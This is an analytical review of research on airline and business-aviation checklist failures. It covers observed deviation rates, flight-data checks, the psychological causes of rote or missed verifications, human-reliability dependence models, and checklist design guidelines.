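A crew that skips a flow loses the second check of the items on the checklist and may also miss items that only the flow covers. At one airline, the descent flow covered the seat belt sign, the pressurization and a scan of the instrument panel for failure warnings. The checklist repeated only the first two, so a pilot who went straight to it never did the scan. Most crews ran this checklist as read-do, which led Dismukes and Berman to suspect that the prescribed procedure did not suit real working conditions.

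The 43 cases in the second row are the closest the study comes to a count of rote responses, but they include different kinds of lapse. Berman and Dismukes describe a captain who answered "Closed" to the challenge "Doors?" while looking down at his flight bag. The aft cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake. Another captain, when asked about the air supply from the auxiliary power unit (a small onboard engine), looked at the switch and answered "On," but it was off. He may have been looking without seeing, perceiving the setting he expected instead of the actual one.

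Berman judged where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads. He could not detect a pilot who faced the panel but looked elsewhere, and he could wrongly count a response as rote when the pilot had checked the item by moving only their eyes. Airline manuals were also often vague about whether a pilot had to look again at an item from the flow or could answer from memory. Some items can only be answered from memory, such as whether the ground crew has signaled that its equipment is clear. The true number of rote responses could therefore be higher or lower than 43.

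Omitted and incomplete items were nearly as common. At one airline, the answer to "Hydraulics" was "Set and checked," which covered pump switches on the overhead panel and pressure gauges on the forward panel. Some pilots looked only at the switches before giving the full answer. Interruptions explained some omitted items, but in many cases Berman saw nothing that had disturbed the crew.

A badly timed checklist could itself create a hazard. One captain called for the taxi checklist as the aircraft approached a runway intersection, so the first officer was looking down when both pilots should have been looking outside.

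The last row of the table is the Northwest failure, in which nobody started the checklist. In ten of the 13 cases, the other pilot suggested running it, so a missing checklist is apparently much easier to notice than one done poorly.

### How much the crews varied

Berman saw two or fewer checklist deviations on 31 of the flights and between three and 13 on the other 29. Crews who deviated more before takeoff also tended to deviate more later in the flight, with a correlation of 0.54 (1 would be a perfect correlation).

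Dismukes and Berman took this as a sign that some crews habitually followed procedures more closely than others. That is plausible, but Berman, the observer, could also have contributed to the pattern. He recorded more checklist deviations in the aircraft and procedures he knew best, which would tend to raise the count for both halves of a flight. Because nobody else in the cockpit was taking notes, the researchers could not test how consistently he recorded deviations.

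Deviations were no more common on late flights or among pilots in their first year in their seat and aircraft type. Pilots flying together for the first time averaged 22.4 deviations of all kinds, compared with 14.2 for other crews, but only eight flights had such crews. They averaged only slightly more checklist deviations (4.3 against 3.2), and that difference could have been due to chance.

All the crews knew Berman was observing them and had given permission. Some may have behaved more carefully than usual, which would make his counts too low. Captains flew the aircraft on 37 of the 60 flights, and the researchers wondered whether some had chosen to fly because an observer was coming.

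### Who caught the lapses

Pilots call it trapping when someone notices an error and corrects it before it has consequences. Of the 899 deviations, 161, or 18 percent, were trapped. According to the full report, the pilots trapped 129, or 14 percent of all deviations, air traffic controllers trapped 17, Berman himself trapped 11, and flight attendants and aircraft systems trapped two each. In their magazine summary, Berman and Dismukes credit the crews with all 161.

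In some of the 129 cases, pilots corrected their own deviations. The other pilot caught about 100, or 11 percent of all the deviations Berman recorded, which is low for a system that relies on two pilots checking each other.

The correction rate was 35 percent for deviations in primary procedures, 14 percent for those in checklist use and 6 percent for those in monitoring. Of 113 cases in which a pilot omitted a required verification, only one was corrected. By contrast, 25 of 33 problems in coordinating with air traffic control were corrected, often by people outside the cockpit who had a reason to object. Failing to check a switch that is already set correctly has no visible effect, so little prompts anyone to speak up.

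These rates do not show how often a second pilot would miss a wrong setting. To catch a skipped verification, a pilot has to notice that a colleague failed to look, which is harder than noticing an open door or a switch in the wrong position. Berman also could not tell whether pilots had overlooked a deviation or had noticed it and said nothing.

The record for wrongly configured systems is more relevant to safety, and someone corrected 32 of those 62 cases. One of the failures happened at an airline that flew two versions of the 737. On a few of its aircraft, the first officer had to set the pressurization system to flight mode after engine start. On one flight the first officer skipped that step, and the crew then ran two checklists that covered the relevant panel without noticing. Crews did catch other mistakes by using checklists. On another flight, the captain forgot to tune his navigation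 radio for the landing, and the crew noticed when they ran the approach checklist. Some of the 62 systems were not on any checklist, so these figures can't show what share of errors checklists catch.

The researchers traced the outcomes of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights and found that 44, or about 9 percent, put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system set incorrectly. Only five of those 44 were checklist deviations, and in one of the five a pilot responded without looking.

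### Captains and first officers as monitors

First officers serving as pilot monitoring trapped 12.1 percent of the flying captain's deviations, while captains in the same role trapped 27.9 percent of the flying first officer's. The difference was statistically significant, and Dismukes and Berman report that earlier simulator research and accident studies had similar findings.

Deference may be only part of the explanation. A first officer who keeps correcting the captain risks a tense cockpit, but if that were all that mattered, first officers should also have corrected less often than captains when they were the ones flying. In the study, pilots who were flying seldom corrected the pilot monitoring, whatever their rank. First officers corrected 8.5 percent of the captain's deviations, and captains corrected 6.2 percent of the first officer's. Captains may also be better at noticing mistakes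 by the pilot flying, or may feel more responsible for pointing them out.

In the simulator research, pilots of both ranks most often said they stayed silent because the error was too minor to need a response. That may be good judgment in a single case, but it also means a pilot can get used to hearing poor checklist responses and letting them pass.

### Is the error rate under one percent?

Dismukes and Berman argue that these numbers are small relative to the opportunities for error. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 items, and a crew could go wrong on each in several ways, so they estimate that the error rate per opportunity was "probably well under one percent."

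The 197 items are 80 challenges and 117 responses, for one type of aircraft at one airline. At 3.2 checklist deviations per flight, the rate is about 1.6 percent per item, or 4 percent per challenge. It falls below 1 percent only if each of the 197 items counts as at least two opportunities for error, and "well under" 1 percent only if each counts as three or more. Counting this way is defensible, since a pilot can fail to answer, use the wrong words or fail to look, but the rate then depends on how finely someone divides the task.

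The calculation also mixes two kinds of lapse. Only 85 of the 194 deviations concerned the handling of individual items. That is 1.4 per flight, or about 0.7 percent of 197, which supports the researchers' claim without further division. The other 109 concerned a whole checklist, as when a crew skipped the flow or recited the list from memory. If every flight had ten checklists, that is about 18 deviations per 100 lists. Reciting an entire list from memory also counts as only one deviation, however many items are on it.

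Some procedures fail more often than the average suggests. The pilot monitoring is supposed to call out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. Dismukes and Berman estimated that crews missed this call about a third of the time, often by making it only after an automatic chime had reminded them.

None of these rates measures the chance that a checklist will catch a wrong setting, because the study did not count the items that were already wrong when the crew reached them. If the flow is reliable, crews can answer correctly thousands of times without looking, and those answers don't show whether the checklist would catch a wrong setting when the flow fails.

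### Line audits at many airlines

Airlines have gathered similar observations on a larger scale through the Line Operations Safety Audit, in which trained observers ride on scheduled flights and record the crew's errors, the conditions the crew faced and what happened next. Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, explain that airlines must promise not to act against the pilots they observe, or crews would give an "angel performance" and the audit would find little. Of the 60 flights in the Dismukes and Berman study, 39 were part of such an audit.

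An early set of results came from Klinect, Wilhelm and Helmreich (1999), in *Threat and Error Management*. Dismukes and Berman quote its main figures, and Merritt and Klinect give later ones from audits between 2002 and 2006:

| | Klinect and colleagues | Merritt and Klinect | Dismukes and Berman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 314 | 4,532 | 60 |
| Airlines | 3 | 25 | 3 |
| Errors or deviations per flight | 1.84 | About 3 | 15 |
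| Flights with at least one | 64% | About 80% | 100% |

Dismukes and Berman set out to record even trivial deviations and paid special attention to checklists and monitoring, while an audit observer has to cover the whole operation, so their higher count does not mean that their crews were worse. The same difference may help explain why Klinect and colleagues found that crews trapped 36 percent of errors, twice the rate in Dismukes and Berman's later study, because a list that leaves out the smallest errors will contain a larger share that a colleague would bother to correct. In the larger archive, crews failed to detect or respond to about 45 percent of errors.

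Checklist errors were the most common kind of procedural error in that archive, but they made up only 5 percent of the errors that led to another error or an undesired aircraft state. Mistakes in flying the aircraft by hand or setting its flight controls made up 36 percent. Dismukes and Berman also found that only a small share of checklist deviations were harmful. The likely reason in both cases is that a missed check usually does no harm unless something is already wrong.

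Klinect and colleagues classed 54 percent of errors as intentional noncompliance. Dismukes and Berman declined to separate deliberate deviations from mistakes, because observers often have little evidence of intent. A captain who doesn't call for the before-takeoff checklist may be distracted, or may habitually leave the first officer to start it. Dismukes and Berman did not interview the crews about individual deviations, so they could not settle such cases afterwards.

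*Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) reports that intentional noncompliance also varied widely within a single airline, making up 17 percent of errors in one fleet and 53 percent in another. Across three airlines, errors per flight ranged from 0.86 to 2.5. The airline with the most errors had the smallest share of errors with consequences, at 7 percent. Helmreich and colleagues warn that an airline cannot assume its crews match the average.

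By 2013 the organization that runs the audits had collected more than 20,000 observations at more than 70 airlines, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports the organization's finding that crews who deliberately broke procedure were two to three times more likely to make unintentional errors or to mismanage threats to the flight. Deliberate shortcuts may cause some of the other errors by removing a safeguard. The link may also arise because crews who are careless in one respect are careless in others, or because observers watch a crew more critically after seeing a deliberate violation.

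Continental Airlines audited its crews in 1996 and again in 2000, and trained all its pilots in managing errors after the first audit. Its safety director, quoted by Merritt and Klinect, reported a "sizeable improvement" in checklist use and a 70 percent fall in approaches that did not meet the airline's criteria. The statement includes no figure for checklist use, and without a comparison group it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the training.

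### Flight-control checks on business jets

Before takeoff, pilots move the flight controls through their full range to confirm that nothing is blocking them. The flight data recorder captures this check, unlike a glance at a switch. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade group, used recorder data to measure how often crews did the check. The NTSB had asked for the analysis after a Gulfstream crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, in 2014 with its controls locked.

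NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between January 2013 and December 2015. A check counted as complete only if it moved every required control surface fully in both directions, allowing for sensor accuracy and how each surface was rigged. Crews made only a partial check on 22,458 flights, or 15.62 percent. On another 2,923 flights, or 2.03 percent, they made no valid check of any surface. In total, crews did not complete the check on 17.66 percent of flights.

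This rate is much higher than the airline study's average of about 1 percent per checklist item. The two studies cover different kinds of operator, and the recorder study follows one demanding item across many flights, while the airline average includes many items that a pilot can check at a glance.

Recorders avoid several weaknesses of jumpseat observation. They are present on every flight, so crews have less reason to behave differently on a particular day, and analysts can apply the same definition to every aircraft. But Helmreich and colleagues point out that recorder data reliably show what happened, not why. A forgotten check can look identical to a deliberately skipped one. The data also cannot show whether a pilot read out the item and a colleague answered "Checked."

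NBAA nevertheless attributes the result to complacency and a lack of professional discipline. Its own team found that manufacturers describe the check in different ways, which may also have contributed. A partial check could mean that a pilot ignored a surface altogether or moved it almost far enough.

Only about 1 percent of business aircraft operators had a program for monitoring flight data at the time. Operators who volunteer for such a program may well be more careful than the rest, in which case the rate across business aviation would be higher than 17.66 percent. The study can't test this because it has no data on the other operators.

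NBAA also checked whether compliance changed after the accident. The share of flights with no valid check averaged 2.80 percent before the accident and 1.47 percent after investigators released their preliminary report. Part of that fall may have begun earlier, since the monthly rate peaked at 6.29 percent in January 2013, well over a year before the crash. By the end of 2015 the rate was back up to 2.03 percent. The rate of partial checks did not change significantly and peaked in August 2015, more than a year after the crash. The overall shortfall averaged 17.66 percent up to the final accident report and 17.58 percent in the three months after it.

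## Why a repeated check stops being a check

The counts from ordinary flights record which checks pilots left out, but not why. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, and more than one can fit the same lapse. Dismukes and Berman call their own "somewhat speculative" because they inferred them from what crews did and from research on other tasks. The differences still matter because each explanation predicts that the check will fail on a different kind of flight.

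### Automatic answers

A task people have practiced thousands of times takes very little attention. In the magazine column *Insight*, NASA psychologist Barshi (2021) uses Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, effortless thinking and slow, deliberate thinking to describe the pilot's problem. Expert pilots are supposed to fly smoothly without working out each movement, but then run the checklist slowly and deliberately, although they know it just as well.

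Almost all the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said checklists often became an automatic routine, which some called "sing-song." The researchers compare this to driving a familiar road and realizing you don't remember the last few miles. Dismukes and Berman add that reading every item from a card feels cumbersome to someone who knows the list, and that crews often have to do it when they are in a hurry.

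If this explanation is right, checks should fail most often when the correct answer is not the usual one. In one incident report that Degani and Wiener collected, two pilots with a heavy aircraft on a hot day worked out that they needed flaps 5 for takeoff instead of their usual flaps 1, and both acknowledged this. They then set the takeoff speeds for flaps 1, set the flaps to 1, and confirmed flaps 1 on the checklist. One of them noticed the error halfway down the runway. Having a second pilot did not prevent the error because both had the same habit.

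Pilots can also carry a habit from one aircraft to another. In 1987 an Air New Orleans commuter aircraft crashed after its crew failed to move the RPM levers to the takeoff position. The pilots had only 47 and 15 hours on the type, but both had considerable experience on another aircraft, in which crews set those levers before taxiing. On the new type, setting the levers was the last item before takeoff. The NTSB thought that the pilots, hurried by a controller, may have followed their old habit and believed they had already set the levers.

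Experience should give little protection against this kind of lapse, since experience produces it. That would fit the jumpseat study, in which pilots new to their seat and aircraft type deviated no more than others. But the airlines in that study hired only experienced pilots, so the comparison included no real beginners.

### Seeing the usual setting

A pilot can also look at the right switch and still give the wrong answer. Degani and Wiener explain that perception combines what reaches the eyes with what is already in memory. With practice, a person develops a mental model of a task that speeds up perception but can also override what the person is looking at. Many of the pilots they interviewed said they had at some time looked at a wrongly set item, perceived it as correct, and answered accordingly.

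In one incident, a flight engineer answered that a hydraulic valve was closed when it was open. The captain then told the ground crew that the valve was closed and the system depressurized. But the nose-wheel steering was under pressure, and the tractor's tow bar broke during the pushback. The reporting pilot's only explanation was that someone who looks at the same valve and gauge before every departure may come to expect the valve to be closed and the gauge to read zero.

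Telling a pilot to look can remedy an automatic answer, but it won't remedy this lapse, because the pilot did look and saw the wrong thing. Dismukes and Berman suspect that the risk is greatest when the glance is brief.

Eye-tracking equipment is better than an observer in the jumpseat at distinguishing when a pilot doesn't look from when a pilot looks without seeing. Barshi says NASA's eye-tracking studies found both lapses, but he gives no rates for either.

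### Remembering an earlier flight

Some pilots answer a challenge from memory of setting the item a minute earlier. Dismukes and Berman point out that the memory may come from another flight, an error psychologists call source confusion. For example, a pilot may correctly remember setting the switch, but have done so that morning in a different city.

Barshi thinks the danger is greatest for a tired pilot who has flown several legs and whose memories of the flights run together. If so, short-haul crews should be the most at risk. Items with the same setting on every flight should also be more vulnerable than items whose value changes, because a takeoff speed remembered from yesterday might not match today's. That last prediction is an inference from the theory, and neither Barshi nor Dismukes and Berman tested it.

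### No feedback, and not much time

Suppose a flow leaves a particular switch in the wrong position on one flight in 1,000. A pilot who always answers "Set" without looking will be right on the other 999. At five flights a day, the pilot will give a wrong answer about once every 200 working days, and even then a colleague or a warning light may catch the problem first.

Pilots who handle the controls badly find out at once because the aircraft responds, but those who check badly usually get no such feedback. Dismukes and Berman argue that verification habits can therefore erode slowly without the pilot noticing. Degani and Wiener compare the checklist to a seat belt, which drivers know is important but rarely see help them. Both pairs of researchers infer this erosion; observing it would require following the same pilots over months or years.

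Rushing makes a poor check more likely. Degani and Wiener cite laboratory research showing that people make more errors as they respond faster, and they expect the same of pilots scanning a panel under time pressure. On Delta 1141, the crew began rushing the checklist only after the tower unexpectedly cleared them onto the runway.

Evidence from whole flights is mixed on whether running late contributes to crew error. A 1994 NTSB review of airline accidents attributed to crew error found that 55 percent of the flights were running late, a considerably higher share than among its comparison flights. Dismukes and Berman, who saw no such link on ordinary flights, suggest that lateness may matter mainly in combination with other problems, which would make it more visible in accident records. A late departure is also a poor measure of haste, because a crew can be an hour behind schedule and still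 have plenty of time for the checklist.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

Related research suggests that people are worse at detecting faults when faults are rare, even if they are trying to find them. In a 2005 laboratory study, the vision researchers Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for a target, a task similar to screening luggage by X-ray. Searchers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

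Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported a similar result among radiologists in 2013. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

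One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. Another is that they get so used to answering "no" that they do it before they can stop themselves. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff tested the second explanation in 2007 by letting searchers correct their previous answer. The searchers caught many of their own misses, which suggests that they had seen the target but responded too quickly. Wolfe's group later found that allowing corrections did not solve the problem in every kind of search.

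The 30 percent figure should not be applied to a cockpit, because a checklist tells the pilot where to look, whereas a searcher has to find a target that could be anywhere in a cluttered image. The searcher's quick, habitual "no" is the closer parallel to a rote checklist response.

Swain and Guttmann (1980) made a similar point about control rooms in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft manual for estimating how often people make mistakes. Drawing on experiments and plant experience, they judged that operators are most likely to notice an abnormal display without an alarm during their first look over the panels at the start of a shift, and that fatigue and expectation then quickly reduce the chance until it levels off at a low value.

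If the low-prevalence effect does apply to checklists, then as crews get better at their flows and leave fewer faults for the checklist to catch, they may get worse at spotting the faults that remain.

### Interruptions and forgotten intentions

In 1983, both engines of a Republic Airlines DC-9-82 stopped at 35,000 feet. The main tanks in the wings were empty, but the center tank held all the fuel the flight needed. The crew should have switched on the center tank's pumps during the climb checklist, soon after takeoff.

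During the takeoff, a knob had come off the autopilot panel and distracted both pilots, and the captain called for the climb checklist earlier than usual. The first officer began it, planning to pause partway for the order to retract the flaps. When the order came, followed by a call to change radio frequency, he dealt with both and returned to the list. He later wrote that he may have left the pumps off. The engines restarted at 12,200 feet, and the crew diverted to Las Vegas.

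The psychologist Donald Broadbent told Degani and Wiener that finding one's place in a checklist again depends on a kind of pointer in working memory, which almost any other activity can displace.

Prospective memory is remembering to do something later. In *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes looked for prospective memory failures in voluntary incident reports. In a random sample of 1,299 airline reports submitted in 2001, they found 75 (about 6 percent) that described a memory failure by a pilot. In 74 of these, the pilot forgot to do something they had intended to do. In the other, a crew recalled another flight's clearance instead of their own.

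The researchers sorted the 74 by what seemed to be the main cause:

- In 27 reports, the usual cue for the action was missing or easy to overlook.
- In 19, the pilot forgot to keep watching for the right moment.
- In 14, the pilot did the habitual thing instead of the unusual thing they had planned.
- In 14, the pilot had never formed a clear intention, often because a change of plan required several actions and they thought of only the first.

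The largest group included most of the 13 reports in which a crew landed without clearance. Normally, the approach controller tells a crew to switch to the tower's radio frequency, and they do so immediately. In the examples that Nowinski and colleagues quote, the controller told the crew to wait and switch at a particular point on the approach. By then the instruction was no longer fresh, and nothing noticeable reminded them to switch. Once past the point where they would normally have a clearance, they could also confuse this approach with the many on which they had received one. In most cases they discovered the mistake after landing, when they went to change to the ground controller's frequency and found they were still on the approach frequency.

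In a flow, each action prompts the next. An interruption breaks that sequence, and the pilot then has to remember the next action without a prompt. The Northwest 255 crew had no such prompt for the taxi checklist once they had taxied past the place where they usually ran it.

The 75 reports do not measure how often interruptions cause checklists to fail. They cover all kinds of memory failure, including some that involved neither a checklist nor an interruption. Nowinski and colleagues assigned causes from short written accounts, and they thought they had undercounted because many reports contained too little detail. A share of voluntary reports also cannot be used to estimate the rate per flight.

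### Trusting a colleague and staying quiet

A second pilot may not check at all if the first one is usually right. One captain admitted this in a report that Degani and Wiener quote. The first officer, distracted by a call from the tower, had left out the flaps item, and the crew took off with the flaps up. The captain wrote that with such a "highly competent first officer," he had become a little complacent. Barshi warns pilots to be especially careful when flying with someone they like and trust.

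The captain had good reason to trust his colleague, who no doubt remembered the flaps on nearly every flight. But the captain's check was meant to protect the flight on which his colleague forgot. A checker who looks less carefully at the work of reliable people gives up that protection.

A pilot may also notice a problem and say nothing. Of six Boeing 757 crews Degani observed, two flew a leg without running the checklists for that part of the flight. In both crews, the captain was the pilot monitoring and should have been reading them. Neither first officer commented. Rank may explain their silence, but the legs were also short and the last of the day, and the checklist was brief enough to memorize. Degani and Wiener suggest that a pilot may fear conflict with a colleague who has chosen to depart from procedure.

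Simulator studies by Judith Orasanu, Ute Fischer and their colleagues provide more direct evidence about rank. In Dismukes and Berman's summary, captains challenged the pilot flying more often than first officers did, and tended to give commands where first officers hinted. Pilots of both ranks were more likely to challenge high-risk errors. First officers were less likely to speak up if the correction would embarrass the captain.

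The two most common reasons pilots gave for not challenging an error were that they judged it too minor and that they had not noticed it. Encouraging first officers to be assertive can help only with errors they have noticed. Crews also have no obvious way to tell whether a missed check is minor, because the danger depends on whether the unchecked switch is in the wrong position.

### The arithmetic of two checks

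Suppose two pilots each miss an error once in 100 times. Both will miss it once in 10,000 times only if the second pilot's chance of missing it is the same whether or not the first pilot missed it. The explanations above suggest that it often won't be, because the same expectation can mislead both pilots and the second may rely on the first.

Swain and Guttmann, writing about nuclear plants, thought it "most unusual" for a worker and the person checking the work to be fully independent. They thought complete dependence, in which the checker misses everything the worker got wrong, was more common in general but unlikely for a checker. They therefore defined three levels of dependence between these extremes.

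*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the five formulas from the final 1983 edition of the handbook, whose method is called THERP. In the table, N is the chance that the second check would fail if it were independent. Each formula gives the chance that the second check fails when the first has failed. The last two columns use N = 0.01, and the final column also assumes that the first check misses one error in 100.

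| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the second check also fails | Errors missed by both, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 1% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 5.95% | About 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 15.1% | About 15 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 50.5% | About 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

All five formulas have the same structure. The one for low dependence can be written as 1/20 + (19/20)N, as if the second check repeated the first one's failure on one occasion in 20 and worked independently on the other 19. The second check would repeat the failure on one occasion in seven for moderate dependence and one in two for high dependence.

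If the checks are moderately dependent and the second pilot becomes ten times more careful, so that N falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the chance that the second check also fails drops only from 15.1 to 14.4 percent. Reducing the dependence from moderate to low, with N still at 0.01, lowers that chance to about 6 percent. Under these formulas, making the second pilot less influenced by the first answer can therefore help more than making them more careful.

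Swain and Guttmann also give guidelines for choosing a level. Dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time and space, when they are functionally related, and when the people doing them have similar status, training and responsibilities. It can also come from a shared influence, such as what both people expect to see. If in doubt, the analyst should choose the higher level.

Two pilots checking the same lever within seconds meet most of those conditions. A primed check adds another, because the second pilot has heard the answer before looking. Under the guidelines, the pilots' difference in rank would be a reason to assume lower dependence, but the simulator studies suggest that it also makes a first officer less willing to speak. The guidelines therefore do not give one correct level of dependence for a cockpit, but they offer little support for assuming that the two checks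 are independent.

Dependence can also mean that one error makes another less likely. Swain and Guttmann mention workers who take extra care after making a mistake, and rivals who are eager to find each other's mistakes. They left such cases out of the model because people in nuclear plants usually cooperate.

### How reliable the numbers are

The formulas are more exact than the evidence behind them. Swain and Guttmann recommended using real data on dependence when available, and offered the model for cases without it. They say they first described human performance from their experience and the available data, then chose convenient mathematics to fit the description. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gives no documented technical basis for the values of one in 20, one in seven and one in two. The handbook recommended that others revise these values, but analysts have used them unchanged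 for more than 40 years.

Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from an experiment in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. In one pair of actions, five of 15 students failed the first, and one of those five also failed the second, a conditional failure rate of 20 percent. The researchers assumed that the second action would fail only once in 1,000 times if it were independent, and so calculated a dependence of about 20 percent, between the handbook's moderate and high levels. Their estimates for the eight pairs they report range from 20 to 100 percent.

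Those estimates are probably too high. Students failed the first action in these pairs between 6 and 33 percent of the time, so an independent failure rate of one in 1,000 for the second action seems optimistic. If the true rate were one in ten, the same 20 percent would imply a dependence of only 11 percent. The estimate for each of the eight pairs also rests on just one or two students who failed both actions. The experiment tested one person doing both actions, not a second person checking the first, and Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary.

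The handbook's figures for skipped items need similar caution. Degani and Wiener quote its estimates of one omission per 100 items when a checklist has no way to tick items off and three per 1,000 when it does, but they do not describe the data behind either figure. Swain and Guttmann drew their error rates from a mixture of nuclear plants, simulators, other industries, military work, laboratory tasks and expert opinion. They considered the results good enough for comparing one arrangement with another, or for roughly comparing plants.

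At the airline whose lists contained 80 challenges, the two rates would mean about 0.8 omissions per flight without ticking and 0.24 with it. Observing from the jumpseat, Berman recorded 0.7 omitted, incomplete or incorrect items per flight. Only some of those were omissions, so the rate of one in 100 may be somewhat high for airline pilots, but it is not absurd. The comparison cannot test the claim that ticking items off reduces omissions threefold.

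### The dispute over "complacency"

Accident investigators and pilots often put all these lapses down to complacency. Psychologists disagree about whether the word explains anything.

In a 2010 review of how people supervise automated systems, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency depends on where people direct their attention. In the experiments they reviewed, people missed more failures of a reliable automated system when they were also doing other tasks. The effect appeared in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. On this account, a busy person moves attention away from something that rarely goes wrong, often without deciding to.

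The 1,000-foot call, which crews often miss, fits this description. Crews are often busy at that point, and Dismukes and Berman suggest that complacency about the reliable chime may be one reason they make the call late.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that complacency is a folk model, an everyday label that sounds like a scientific explanation. Saying that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency is circular when the missed warning is the only evidence of complacency. Definitions of complacency tend to substitute other broad terms, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, without identifying anything a researcher could measure. An investigator can therefore apply the word to almost any failure after the fact, and no observation could show that it was wrong.

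Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had made a more specific objection in 2000. A person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them continuously. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes miss a fault, so a missed fault is not evidence of complacency. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the person should have looked, given how often faults occur and what else needed attention, and then show that they looked less often.

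Parasuraman and Manzey's approach meets part of Dekker and Hollnagel's objection, because experimenters can vary the workload and the system's reliability and measure what people detect. That does not make every use of the word "complacency" scientific, because investigators who have only the outcome still cannot tell whether a pilot's attention had drifted, whether the pilot looked and saw the wrong thing, or whether an interruption had removed the cue.

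Moray and Inagaki's test gives an unusual result when applied to checklists. The airline's manual requires the pilot to look every time, so answering without looking breaks the procedure whatever the pilot's state of mind. But it may not be a bad use of attention, because on a crowded taxiway a second look at a switch that is almost always right may take the place of a look outside.

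## Design rules and the support for each

Pilots have to repeat checklists, but an airline can change what they say, how many items they read and when they read them. Degani and Wiener propose 16 guidelines for doing this. They describe the guidelines as considerations, not specifications, and warn that some conflict with each other. Most of the guidelines come from watching flights, interviewing pilots and reading incident reports. Degani and Wiener did not test whether crews who followed the guidelines caught more errors.

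The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (2006), known as CAP 676, gives similar advice. It covers only paper checklists for emergencies and malfunctions, so it applies to normal checklists by analogy. It cites Degani and Wiener's study as a source, so its agreement with that study is not independent confirmation.

| Rule | Failure it targets | Main support |
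|---|---|---|
| Answer with the actual value | A pilot says "set" without noticing a wrong setting | Incident reports and judgement |
| Give one answer per component | One word covers several controls, some of them unchecked | Inference from observed flights |
| Put the most critical items first | An interruption comes before the crew reach them | Judgement and one accident |
| Group items by panel | The crew skip an item or lose their place | A related experiment and judgement |
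| Split long lists | The crew skip an item or take shortcuts | Pilots' complaints and memory research |
| Repeat a few critical items | The crew forget a setting, or a change of plan makes it wrong | Accident and incident reports |
| Announce that the list is complete | A pilot takes an unfinished list for a finished one | Observed flights and an incident report |
| Restart or mark the place | The crew skip items after an interruption | Memory research and judgement |
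| Run the list at a quiet moment | The crew rush, or look down when they should look out | Incident reports |

### What the pilot says

Degani and Wiener recommend that the response to a checklist item state the item's actual status or value whenever possible. Many of the cards they examined gave "set," "check" or "completed" as the answer. In one incident, a tired crew rushing to leave late at night still had landing speeds on their airspeed displays. At that checklist item, both pilots looked and saw the speed markers in what seemed a normal arrangement, and one replied "checked and set." They noticed the mistake during the takeoff roll. The pilot who reported the incident suggested answers such as "Altimeters 30.10," which take no longer to say.

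If a pilot says a number aloud, a colleague who knows the right one can compare them. The rule can still fail. The first officer on Delta 1141 apparently gave values without looking, and the hot-day crew confirmed the wrong flap setting aloud. The rule probably helps most with values that change on almost every flight, such as takeoff speeds, because the pilot has no habitual answer to give.

The wording on the card matters too. Degani and Wiener call for the "desired status or the value" in their guideline, but for the actual one in their discussion of it. If the card reads "Flaps: 5," a pilot can recite the answer without looking at the flaps. A blank after "Flaps" avoids this, but the crew then have to compare the answer with their takeoff calculation.

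The rule of one answer per component is supported by exchanges like those Berman saw, in which "Set and checked" covered hydraulic switches on one panel and gauges on another. The 1990 guidelines do not include this rule. If the switches and gauges each need an answer, a pilot who looked only at the switches has to either notice that the gauges still need checking or make a separate false statement about them. A colleague can also hear when an answer is missing. However, the rule makes the list longer, and crews can still run the answers together. Swain and Guttmann similarly found nuclear plant operators doing several steps and then ticking them all off at once.

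The UK Civil Aviation Authority says the words on a checklist should match the labels in the cockpit exactly. Manufacturers use different names for the same control, so the switch for starting an engine may be a master lever, a start lever or an engine switch. Some pilots replaced the standard words with their own, such as "fuel—we are OK," or gave a thumbs-up. Degani and Wiener warn that a colleague may then miss an error or lose track of the list. They thought these pilots found the official wording cumbersome or wanted to seem individual or highly competent.

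### Order and grouping

Degani and Wiener want the most critical checklist items to come first. A captain usually calls for the taxi checklist when the aircraft is clear of obstacles on the ramp and the crew know their route. Degani and Wiener argue that the crew are most likely to complete the first item then, and less likely to complete each later one because there is more time for an interruption.

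They did not measure how quickly the chance falls. If, for example, there were a 1 percent chance after each item of an interruption that ended the checklist for good, the crew would reach the fifth item on 96 percent of flights and the fiftieth on 61 percent. The order would then matter much more on a long list.

Delta 1141 fits this argument, since the crew reached the flaps item only after they had begun to hurry. Degani and Wiener think designers put critical items late so that crews check them close to takeoff. Putting flaps early did not help on Northwest 255, where they were the first item on a taxi checklist that the crew never started.

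The guidelines also recommend listing items in the order of the cockpit panels, for example from the top of the overhead panel downwards. The checklist then follows the same route as the flow, so pilots have only one route to learn. Degani and Wiener expect this to help a crew find their place after an interruption. If panel order would put a critical item late in the list, they usually recommend placing it earlier.

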